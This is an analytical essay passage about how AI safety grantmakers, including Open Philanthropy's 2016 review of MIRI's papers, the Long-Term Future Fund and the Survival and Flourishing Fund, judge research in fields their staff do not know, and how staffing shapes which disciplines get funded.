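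### The verdicts

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisors.

| Paper | Soares's forecast of a "good" outside review | What the outsiders thought | How the advisors rated its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | 10% | An important milestone | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
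| Inductive coherence | 20% | Neither was much impressed | Slightly below typical |
| Predicting with delayed feedback | 8% | Both thought it added little | Slightly below typical |

The first paper describes software that can reason about a chain of programs, each checking the next. To get around Gödel's obstacle, it assumes that a number of extremely large infinite sets exist, and the length of the chain depends on that number. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisors wrote that they weren't well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit, although one found it impressive. They doubted its relevance because they expected practical AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

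The second paper gives an algorithm that assigns provisional probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. One outsider complained that it was hopelessly slow and that a user who stopped it early would have no idea how far off the answer was. The other said its importance was partly subjective and could not say how hard the result was to obtain. The advisor thought it "very possible" that he or she had misjudged the work.

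The third paper's two outside reviewers disagreed about matters of fact. The paper concerns a forecaster who may have to wait longer and longer to learn whether each prediction was right. The first reviewer knew of no other paper that allowed unlimited delays, but the second listed nine related works and pointed out that at least two of them did. The first thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the second thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct proof. Only the second found a specific gap in the central proof. If the funder had hired only one of them, its view of the paper's originality and difficulty would have depended on which one it chose.

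Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. The staff compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Some thought that a well-executed version of the research could still be valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

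### A small grant and a polite reply

Open Philanthropy's staff had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. They thought any figure from zero to that amount was defensible, and settled on $500,000 for one year, despite what they called strong reservations.

Much of the case for making any grant had little to do with the five papers. MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, and it had inspired other people whose work Open Philanthropy liked. It also shared the funder's values, "particularly with respect to effective altruism". Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff also considered that they might have misjudged the research, in which case few other funders would step in.

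MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. In a longer reply, Soares agreed with nearly everything in the harshest review of the delayed-feedback paper. He conceded that the proof the other reviewer had criticized was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. But he disputed the suggestion that a simpler standard method would have worked, because the paper contains an example on which that method fails.

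Soares's main defence was that reviewers had read the second and third papers separately, while MIRI valued them as a pair. One gives a way to assign probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of each digit in pi. The obvious methods for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction. Soares had told Beckstead before the reviews that he counted the two papers as a single result. He had also suggested another paper, which he thought would do better with outsiders than the reflection paper, but Open Philanthropy did not include it.

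MIRI's researchers also had a general reason to distrust reviews that judged technical difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its senior researcher, argued in comments written beforehand that the most useful ideas in AI safety would look simple once someone had found them, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think they were obvious. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to defend bad research. One sceptic replied that if MIRI could not convince Dewey, who had worked with it before and spent more than 100 hours on it, the more likely explanation was that the research was on the wrong track.

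Soares's forecasts help a little in interpreting the reviews. He expected the reviewers to be indifferent, and they mostly were, so their indifference was weak evidence against MIRI. But he had also written that he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws, and one of them did find a gap in a proof. On the other hand, he had given the reflection paper only a 10 percent chance of a good review, and its only outside reader admired it.

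The published criticism may have cost MIRI donations from other funders. With four days left in MIRI's next fundraiser, Soares estimated that it had raised between 35 and 60 percent of what he expected from past campaigns. Donors may have taken the review seriously, or assumed that Open Philanthropy would now cover MIRI's expenses.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He gave mature agent-foundations research about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10 percent chance once he allowed for competing approaches. He thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted someone to fund MIRI, partly because he respected the researchers who disagreed with him and partly because nobody else was likely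 to do the work. But he thought the institute was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

In October of that year, Open Philanthropy recommended granting MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the previous rate but still below the figure it had rejected in 2016. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, highly regarded among machine learning researchers, and considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. The staff had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. They also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because they had by then made several other grants in the field.

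MIRI said in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the funder now thought better of the institute's technical output. Open Philanthropy had indeed become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, but the balance of the advisors' opinions still left it sceptical that the research was valuable.

Critics thought one review was too little to justify such a large grant. One compared it with the European Research Council's starting grants, which are worth about €1.5 million, and argued that a panel of experts should have compared competing proposals. When this critic asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. Open Philanthropy had published pages of reviews with its 2016 decision but published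 none with this grant, which was more than seven times as large.

Whether one review can justify such a change depends on how often weak research excites a reviewer. Suppose, for illustration, that a valuable research programme excites one outstanding reviewer in five and a worthless one excites one in twenty. A funder initially thinks the programme is equally likely to be either. After seven unexcited reviews, the chance that it is valuable falls from 50 to 23 percent. An eighth, enthusiastic review raises it to 55 percent. That review has such a large effect because enthusiasm is rare, while most reviewers would be unexcited by either kind of programme. If worthless programmes excite one reviewer in ten, the same eight reviews leave the chance at 47 percent.

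The calculation assumes that reviewers judge independently and that the funder counts everyone it asked, including those who were unimpressed. A funder that keeps asking until it finds an enthusiastic reviewer, and then ignores the others, can justify almost any grant. Open Philanthropy did acknowledge that its advisors remained sceptical. But outsiders cannot tell how many people it consulted about logical induction, or whether the reviewer who admired the theorem valued it as mathematics or as a contribution to AI safety. That distinction matters a lot to a funder whose purpose is to reduce risk.

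### From technical reviews to averaged votes

Open Philanthropy made another grant to MIRI in February 2019, and a later addition brought it to $2,652,500 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the staff saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outside advisors read material from several large grantees, met to discuss them, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals, so a single supporter could still influence the result. If one of five members wanted to give an organisation $5 million and the others wanted to give it nothing, it would get $1 million, whereas a majority vote would leave it with nothing. Open Philanthropy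 hoped that involving more people would make its judgments less idiosyncratic. It admitted that it had struggled to understand these grantees well enough to oversee them, and that other donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

Open Philanthropy had chosen the professors who served as reviewers in 2016 for their knowledge of the mathematics, while it chose the committee's outside advisors because it trusted them and they knew the organisations. Such advisors can tell whether a grantee is well run and has room for more money, but they may be no better than the staff at spotting a gap in a proof.

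The same committee recommended Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750 over two years, in 2020. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it made up roughly 60 percent of the institute's expected budget for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). For both the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy referred readers to its earlier reasoning and reported no new technical review. Its four grants to MIRI totaled about $14.6 million, and the only detailed outside reviews it published covered the first $500,000. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in 2022 and handed the work to its own teams.

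### Whose field was it?

The 2016 reviewers supplied information that the staff lacked. Neither Beckstead nor Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would likely have found the gap in the delayed-feedback proof or known how few people could have written the reflection software. The reviewers' doubts were also the main reason the staff rejected the larger grant.

To choose a reviewer, the staff first had to decide what field each paper belonged to. The delayed-feedback paper looked like online learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes predictions one at a time, so they sent it to people who knew that literature. Those reviewers asked why it ignored standard tools and efficiency. Soares had predicted the first complaint. He wrote that MIRI had borrowed the framework for an unusual purpose, and that the usual simplifications would have made the results useless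 for it. He gave a similar answer to the complaint that the inductive-coherence algorithm was too slow. The ideal theories of reasoning that he wanted to improve on cannot run on any computer, so he considered a very slow algorithm progress.

Both sides had a point. As a contribution to online learning, the paper was minor and had a faulty proof. Its difficulty and speed mattered less if it was a step towards a theory of ideal reasoning, but the online-learning experts were poorly placed to judge how big a step it was. A generalist with a question about administrative law knows to look for an expert in a law school, but only someone who already understood the paper could have told Open Philanthropy which kind of expert to ask.

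The noise model treated advice as a way to estimate a proposal's quality more accurately. In this case the advice also changed what "quality" meant. The outside reviewers could determine whether a proof was valid, and MIRI accepted their correction. To judge whether the theorem would make AI safer, they had to guess what future AI systems would look like, and skill in checking proofs does not make that guess reliable.

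Only the four advisors were asked to make that guess, and they had their own views about what AI safety research should be. All four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed research on problems in machine learning, and MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work along those lines. One advisor contrasted inductive coherence with a recent fix for overconfidence in a popular learning algorithm, and gave the fix as an example of good research. Another, asked for better approaches than the delayed-feedback paper, listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt but warned that the list was "very biased".

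None of this proves that they judged MIRI unfairly. People who think machine learning is the best route to safe AI will naturally work on it and rate the alternatives lower. Dewey, who talked with them at length, thought their opinions came mostly from technical knowledge and research taste. He also observed that the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, which would be surprising if they had not understood the papers. Still, four people who wrote a paper together are likely to share assumptions. Some of the advisors also discussed the papers with one another before finishing their reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

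Christiano's optimism is equally ambiguous. He had worked with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might see more value in its research because he understood the problem better. He might also have been favourable because he liked his former collaborators. As in the studies of peer review, knowledge and favouritism tend to come from the same experience, and we can't tell them apart from one advisor's opinion.

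Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a major advance, mostly because a very small number of philosophers had studied it closely and told him so. Few other philosophers supported it, which he attributed to social barriers and poor communication. Few AI researchers supported agent foundations either, but he took this as evidence against the research because he knew of no comparable experts who had examined it and come away impressed. A few months later, Open Philanthropy found one well-qualified expert who admired the research, which by Dewey's standard could make a large difference.

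Staff who don't know a field therefore depend on whoever can vouch for the experts. In 2017 one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors vouched for the new reviewer. This is a sensible way to avoid cranks, but it works best for experts the advisors already know or can assess. A logician or a philosopher of mathematics with no connection to machine learning might have understood logical induction better but would not have met the criteria. If several advisors from different disciplines each recommended reviewers independently, the choice would depend less on one network. The staff would still have to decide whom to believe when experts from different disciplines disagreed.

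### The money and the research afterwards

The case only partly supports the staff-expertise argument. Unfamiliarity made the staff cautious, and they sought advice mostly from a discipline closer to the mainstream of AI. This fits the argument, yet a programme that most of the advisors doubted went on to receive millions of dollars. MIRI's place in effective altruism probably explains much of this. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make a comparable grant to a laboratory on the basis of one glowing review, and that it did so for MIRI because of its shared values, distinctive perspective and history. An unknown group of logicians with the same five papers would have had none of those advantages and might never have received a review.

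Later events have supported the advisors' judgment of usefulness more than MIRI's hopes. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built with deep learning, and the advisors had expected agent foundations to help least in that case. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgment was about the whole field's prospects and did not mean that MIRI accepted the reviewers' view of its papers. Defenders of theory can reply that basic research often takes decades to produce useful results, and some have since complained that funders neglect it.

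Few grants could receive this much scrutiny. A grantmaker who spent $17 million a year in grants of $500,000 would make 34 grants. At 100 hours per grant, Dewey's share of the work would take 3,400 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work, not counting the time needed to find outside reviewers.

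## Two funds run by part-time judges: the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund have had about three hours for each application, whereas Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, up from 211 in 2020. A manager in Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* estimated that the team's combined work equaled about 1.5 full-time jobs.

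Nearly all the Long-Term Future Fund's managers worked part-time, as do the recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A fund can in principle recruit part-time judges from more fields than a small permanent staff could cover. If it does, and if grantmakers' expertise shapes which disciplines they support, it should fund more disciplines.

### One investigator and an average score

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how the fund assessed applications in 2023. One manager, the principal investigator, weighed an application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022 and then 2.5 until July 2023, when the fund raised it to 2.9 because donations had fallen while applications had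 grown in number and quality.

In Zhang's session, two managers gave different accounts of how many people judge an application. One said two or three, while the other said that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of applications and the chair then did a quick check.

An applicant can be better off if managers who don't know the proposal's field decline to score it. Suppose a manager who knows law gives a legal proposal the top score of 5, and two colleagues who can't judge it each give a cautious 1. The average is 2.3, so the proposal would have passed in early 2022 but not a year later. If the two colleagues leave it unscored, the average is 5 and it passes at any of the three bars.

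The fund approved 16 percent of applications in 2020 and 30 percent in the year to March 2023. In the noise model, a judge who approves 16 percent of familiar proposals approves only about 2 percent of equally good unfamiliar ones, but the second figure rises to about 15 percent if the judge approves 30 percent of familiar proposals. Applicants from unfamiliar fields should therefore do best when money is plentiful.

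The fund's description of how it would spend a very small budget fits this prediction. If it had only $100,000 to spend in six months, some managers and advisers would make no biosecurity grants. But that could reflect their priorities more than any difficulty in judging biology. One manager in Zhang's session thought the fund had already supported too much biology and should have given AI higher priority.

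### Who counts as an expert

In a 2018 forum exchange, Dunja and Matt Fallshaw, the fund's chair, disagreed about what qualified its new managers to assess research. Fallshaw said he had followed the field for more than ten years, had served on MIRI's board and still spent nearly half his time on MIRI projects. He said he had chosen his colleagues for qualities including intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that they would consult suitable experts whenever they felt they knew too little.

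This did not satisfy Dunja, who had criticised another effective altruist foundation over its research grants and wanted every proposal to be reviewed by people with a track record in its discipline. Dunja argued that someone who merely likes the idea of a vaccine cannot tell whether the proposed methods will work or whether another team is already using better ones. Dunja also wanted AI projects reviewed by specialists in the relevant branch of AI, ethics projects by ethicists, and interdisciplinary projects by both.

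Dunja accepted that no standing team could cover every field, and said the managers should act like journal editors, who screen papers and pick the reviewers. If academics were biased against the fund's concerns, Dunja suggested, the managers could ask them only about specific points of method. Open Philanthropy had divided the work in much the same way in 2016, when it asked professors about MIRI's proofs and its own advisors about MIRI's usefulness.

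Fallshaw's policy of consulting experts when necessary is sensible, but it works only if managers notice what they don't know and have time to find the right person. They had little time even then. In a public question session that December (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018), Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, said he expected to work three or four hours a week on grants, more than his colleagues. He planned to judge whether a plan was likely to work according to his own picture of what mattered, rather than use a scoring rubric, and he expected to turn down some very capable applicants because he didn't share their assumptions. He could therefore reject a political scientist's application even if he understood the political science perfectly.

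By December 2020 the fund had five volunteer managers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). A questioner calculated that AI had received about 19 times as much of the fund's money as pandemics, which had received five grants worth $114,000. The questioner also asked why almost all the managers had AI backgrounds, and whether whoever chose them had also chosen the fund's priorities.

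Jonas Vollmer ran EA Funds, the organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund. He told a questioner that few people applied for grants to prevent pandemics, and that AI deserved priority both on the merits and because the fund was better placed to support it. The questioner doubted that waiting for applications was a good way to find biosecurity work, since the large organisations in that field were unlikely to apply. By the same person's count, Open Philanthropy, a large funder with salaried judges, had spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity, so the fund with part-time judges was far more concentrated on AI.

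In March 2021 EA Funds appointed three regular managers, all of whom had studied computer science. Bergal had a degree in it from MIT. Gleave had studied it at Cambridge and was finishing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley. Habryka had studied computer science and mathematics at Berkeley. The critics' claim about narrow training was accurate of these three managers, though it fitted Open Philanthropy's leaders only loosely.

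EA Funds acknowledged that the team's expertise was mostly in AI and in macrostrategy, the study of what most affects humanity's long-term future. It planned to keep getting outside advice on other subjects. It might also appoint experts in those subjects, but it tentatively preferred generalists because each subject attracted so few applications.

There is a good case for that preference. A nuclear policy specialist who saw three relevant proposals a year would spend most of their time judging proposals outside their field, where they have no special advantage. A generalist could ask an adviser about those three and still compare them with the rest. But scholars in other fields who see a team of computer scientists may decide not to apply, and the small number of applications then becomes a reason not to hire anyone from their field.

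By 2023 the managers' backgrounds were somewhat more varied. Alongside Bergal and Habryka, the team included Caleb Parikh, who had worked on global health policy, and Linch Zhang, a former programmer who had moved into forecasting and research on existential risk. The fund was looking for a new chair, and one manager's first requirement was deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment, because most of the fund's technical grants were in that field. The manager did not want "non-technical people" to set the research agenda. Hiring this way makes a team better at judging the field it already funds most.

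### Where the money went in one round

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, an unusually detailed account of the first grants under the 2021 team, lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795. The table sorts them by subject, though a few could go in more than one row.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, including training and outreach | 11 | $752,044 | 46% |
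| AI forecasting and strategy | 3 | $202,270 | 12% |
| Economics of AI | 1 | $71,500 | 4% |
| Law | 1 | $135,000 | 8% |
| Pandemics and biology | 5 | $204,417 | 12% |
| General work on catastrophic risk, reasoning and productivity | 6 | $285,564 | 17% |

Grants in the three AI rows totaled about five times those for pandemics and biology, compared with about 19 times in the earlier count. The regular managers were still computer scientists, so their training can't explain the change. COVID-19 had probably made more people want to work on pandemics. One round is little evidence, but it suggests that the supply of proposals can greatly change how a fund divides its money while its judges' training stays the same.

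The round's only grant for law, its third largest, went to the Legal Priorities Project, which hired academics to do legal research on the long-term future. So a team of computer scientists, with three temporary guest managers, was willing to make a large grant for legal scholarship. However, the project was part of the effective altruism community, and a manager of EA Funds' animal welfare fund was a board member or adviser. A law professor with no such connection would have been a harder test of the team's willingness to fund legal research.

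Gleave's report on a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi shows how one manager judged work outside his field. Shimi wanted to move into AI safety after a doctorate on distributed computing, which concerns how separate computers coordinate. Gleave, though a computer scientist, wrote that he didn't know the area well enough to judge Shimi's papers. He noted that they had appeared at reasonable conferences but had only six citations, and he relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI. In a small community, the best-informed judge often has a conflict of interest. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, knew Shimi's AI work well because he was mentoring him, so he took no part in the vote.

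The fund gave a rough idea of how its managers ranked different subjects in 2023. Zhang and Parikh sorted six months of applications by average score, drew a random sample and turned it into fictional examples for donors. With $1 million to spend, the fund would support a technology policy consultant advising an American think tank. It would need about $5 million before it paid $2,500 for a paper on antitrust law and AI safety, and $10 million before it paid for a master's degree in conflict and security. It would also need $10 million before it funded a software engineer's alignment research. The examples show no obvious penalty for non-technical work. However, there are few of them, and managers scored applications carefully only when the applications were close to the bar for funding.

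Researchers would struggle to repeat the 2021 count for later years because, under Bergal, the fund stopped requiring detailed reports and let some grantees stay out of its public database.

### Little time and familiar names

When Bergal prepared to step down as chair in 2023, she described a fund that had outgrown its staffing. Managers typically worked between three and ten hours a week, they had no boss to hold them to deadlines, and many soon left to focus on their main jobs. From January 2022 to April 2023 the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, while the average wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Managers no longer discussed grants much, and Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

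For an out-of-field proposal, the loss of discussion may matter more than the delays. In April 2019, the managers voted independently and then talked until they reached a consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). A manager who understood an unusual application could explain it to the others. Once most applications had a single evaluator, the result depended much more on who happened to receive each one.

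Lack of time also favoured people the managers already knew. In 2019 one manager wrote that a plan had seemed good but he had no time to assess the applicant, and that this probably explained why so many grants went to people the team had met. Rebecca Kagan, who left the fund after FTX collapsed in late 2022, said that managers short of time relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, so the fund easily supported effective altruists but was much less likely to find promising outsiders. New organisations and unfamiliar theories about how to do good were at a disadvantage because they took longest to evaluate.

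Kagan wanted managers with "more time and less expertise", the opposite of what the staff-expertise argument recommends, because the experts the fund recruited were too busy to do the job well. She also thought that more people could do the job than the fund assumed, and that it had recruited from too narrow a pool. If she is right, a political scientist applying from outside the movement would do better with a full-time generalist than with a distinguished political scientist who has three hours a week. The expert would judge the work better but might never get to it, while the generalist would have time to find out who the applicant was and ask someone about the work.

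The fund's recruitment helps explain why part-time managers did not bring much variety. EA Funds kept its 2021 search private and found candidates through its own networks. It received 66 new applications for the managers' posts at three of its funds. The four people who made the appointments included Nick Beckstead and Claire Zabel, who had both led grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds argued that managers control a lot of money and see sensitive information, so it needed people whose judgment it could check. It added that directly recommended candidates did substantially better on anonymised work tests.

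That counts in the network's favour, but people from the same network probably set and marked the tests. Candidates had to evaluate a grant and suggest new projects, and someone well versed in effective altruist thinking could more easily guess what the markers considered a good answer.

The guest managers were supposed to add a greater diversity of viewpoints. One of the first three, Hubinger, was an alignment researcher at MIRI.

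Open Philanthropy had also historically supplied about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget. EA Funds reported in 2023 that the chairs of two of its funds, including Bergal, had worked for Open Philanthropy while chairing them. To become more independent, EA Funds asked Open Philanthropy to match other donors' gifts instead of granting money directly.

### Recommenders with money to allocate

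The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits new recommenders for each round and combines their opinions in a way that protects minority views. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how valuable an additional dollar would be at each level of funding. Software then simulates each recommender spending a share of the budget, always giving the next dollar to the applicant for whom their curves value it most. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their curves. The donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, decide how much money to allocate according to each recommender's judgment, and they can adjust the final amounts.

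Suppose six recommenders control $1 million each. One, a historian, thinks a $300,000 project on the history of technology treaties is the best in the round, and the other five see little value in it. The project can get its $300,000 from the historian's share. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a score of 5 from the historian and 1 from each of the others would average 1.7, which is below every bar the fund used.

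In principle, a single recommender from a neglected discipline can direct substantial funding to it. But the fund must first choose such a person, and the donors must trust that person with a large enough share of the money. Donors who cannot judge work in a discipline such as history may also find it hard to judge its experts.

The fund's 2025 round had a main track and two smaller ones, called Freedom and Fairness, each with its own recommenders. Each track also had its own theme, so a difference in the fields they funded would not show how the recommenders' backgrounds affected their choices. Showing that would require two groups of recommenders to evaluate the same applications with the same instructions.

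The turnover of recommenders would allow a weaker test, because many organisations apply year after year. If a legal group did well only when a lawyer was among the recommenders, that would support the staff-expertise argument. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. Another reason for the turnover, according to Zhang, is that applicants can't easily learn to please judges who keep changing.

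### Scott Alexander's dilemma

In 2026 the writer Scott Alexander, who has served as a recommender, cited the fund when he questioned how scarce good grantmakers are. He was responding to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), which appealed for people to apply to Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser wrote that if his organisation hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit unspent for another year.

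Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has people who know the community, but may lack long experience in AI safety, move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. They rely on common-sense judgments that an organisation seems good and needs money. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or the fund is doing harm and should stop. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

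Muehlhauser replied that he did not require long experience for most posts. His team had hired several generalists straight from university or graduate school, and they had soon directed a lot of money to grantees. Only senior jobs and specialist ones, such as those in information security or on China, needed years of experience. He added that a good organisation might still lack money because it wanted other donors, because its extra projects fell below Coefficient Giving's funding bar, or because it was waiting for a busy investigator.

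He was less sure about the recommenders' choices. Many of their recent grantees had also received money from Coefficient Giving, which was happy to fund them generously. In some other cases he knew things that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have decided differently. As far as he knew, the recommenders only responded to applications, while he expected his own new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking.

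Alexander's dilemma depends on grants all being about equally hard to judge. A newcomer can see in a month that METR does useful work, partly because other funders have already investigated it, but might learn very little in that time about an unknown group of administrative lawyers. Part-time judging could work well for established organisations and badly for unfamiliar ones, in which case both funders could be acting reasonably.

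The overlap in grantees also suggests that new judges have not led to a very different set of grants. The funders sometimes plan for that overlap. When the Long-Term Future Fund supported David Krueger's AI laboratory at Cambridge in 2021, the fund's managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to want to support him too, so they arranged for the first $120,000 of any such grant to come back to their fund. Both funds also turned down the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington.

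### Giving individuals their own budgets

Regranting relies even more on the lone enthusiast. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded until its collapse in 2022, gave many individuals budgets to grant largely on their own judgment. Manifund, an online funding platform, has since done the same on a smaller scale. Regrantors can support work in their own field without persuading a committee that knows nothing about it.

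The drawback is that bad proposals also need only one supporter. Suppose again that a valuable project excites one judge in five and a worthless one excites one in twenty. If any excited judge can fund a project alone, these are the chances of support:

| Independent judges | Valuable project | Worthless project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 6 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

Limited budgets reduce this problem, because judges who can afford only a few grants must pick their favourites. The calculation also assumes that judges react independently, which is unlikely if they all trained in the same field.

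Zhang thought the Long-Term Future Fund had done better per dollar than the Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which had made some grants that Zhang considered bad, without enough outstanding successes to make up for them. Zhang worked for one of the funds compared and described the assessment as lacking rigour. It also relies on one manager's idea of a bad grant, and someone from a neglected discipline might count some of the same grants as successes. Zhang thought it was too early to judge the quality of Manifund's grants but believed the fund answered applicants faster.

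Speed matters to an outsider who can't wait months for an answer, but regranting does little to widen the range of fields if the budgets go to people the funder already knows. A foundation could let lawyers, historians and political scientists from outside effective altruism allocate a tenth of its regranting money, then compare their grants with the rest after a few years. It would have to decide beforehand who would judge the results, since its own staff might not recognise good work in those fields.

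## Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team, 2023 to 2026

If grantmakers' training determines which fields get money, the mix of grants should change when the staff change. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team is the nearest thing to a test of this. It grew from one grantmaker to several between 2023 and 2026 and hired people who had done safety research. The test is rough because the budget, the leadership and AI systems also changed in those years.

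### One grantmaker for a whole field

Ajeya Cotra wrote *New roles on my team* (2023) to attract applicants. She had been the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants until Max Nadeau joined a week earlier. The AI governance and biosecurity teams had five people each, and the capacity-building team, which helps people enter the field, had eight. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought a larger team could easily double that.

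Cotra thinks a good team in any field stays in touch with the most promising 5 to 30 percent of its grantees and potential grantees. It hears about most of the plausible newcomers, has time to consider a large fraction of them, and later checks what its large grants achieved. Her team had "absolutely nowhere near that level of coverage". She had not had time to open an application form or to get to know academics who might take up safety research.

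Without an application form, people the funder already knew could still seek funding, but a professor with no ties to effective altruism could not. Cotra, who has a degree in computer science, might have judged that professor's proposal perfectly well. Lack of time therefore kept out the same outsiders whose proposals, according to the staff-expertise argument, grantmakers cannot judge.

The team had also kept losing its leaders. Daniel Dewey was the first to run the program. By about 2020 Nick Beckstead was managing Dewey, another grantmaker named Catherine Olsson, and Asya Bergal, who spent half her time on the program. Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left in 2021, and for a while Holden Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones. Cotra began making grants in October 2022 and was soon working full-time on applicants who had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. By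 October 2023 the team had closed most of its old programs. Most of Cotra's grants had gone to groups founded since 2021 or to research that had only recently become possible.

A new person in charge had changed the list of grantees almost completely, as one would expect if staff expertise shapes grantmaking. But Cotra also pointed to rapid progress in AI, and any successor to Beckstead would have had to respond to much more capable language models.

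Cotra noted that technical giving was considerably higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, even though more staff had worked on it earlier. One person can spend a lot by making large grants to a few organisations, so the shortage of staff probably limited the variety of grantees more than the total amount granted.

### Nearly four times the money in a year

Before the team opened a call for proposals in 2025, Favaloro, one of the two economists who now direct the program, explained in a forum comment why it had made so few grants. He agreed that the team had lacked staff, partly because it struggled to hire technical grantmakers. But he said that when the team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

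The second reason looked weaker after the call. In a job advert that November, Open Philanthropy's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), the team reported substantial interest from researchers throughout the year and said it was turning away promising proposals because its three grantmakers had no time to investigate them. Either these researchers had previously lacked a way to apply, or the offer of money had led them to develop new projects.

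According to the same advert, the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. The 2025 total was above $150 million, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for trainees in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. The most recent figures, in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), cover a wider portfolio that includes security and work to bring people into the field.

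| Year | Technical team's grants | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding together |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $25 million | – |
| 2023 | about $25 million by October | – |
| 2024 | $40 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | over $150 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | over $1 billion expected |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million from the wider portfolio in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its total giving grew by more than 50 percent in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so funding for technical AI safety grew much faster than the rest.

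The money also grew faster than the staff. Cotra handled about $25 million in 2023, while three grantmakers sharing $130 million would handle about $43 million each. To keep up, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, which saves time but leaves fewer people to notice a mistake about an unfamiliar subject.

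### What the new grantmakers knew

The new grantmakers were much closer to the research than Favaloro and his co-director, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan. Nadeau had studied how well AI systems withstand unusual or hostile inputs (robustness) and what happens inside neural networks (interpretability). Jake Mendel, who joined in November 2024, had also worked on interpretability. His staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel*, lists a degree in physics, a master's in mathematics and a research post at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

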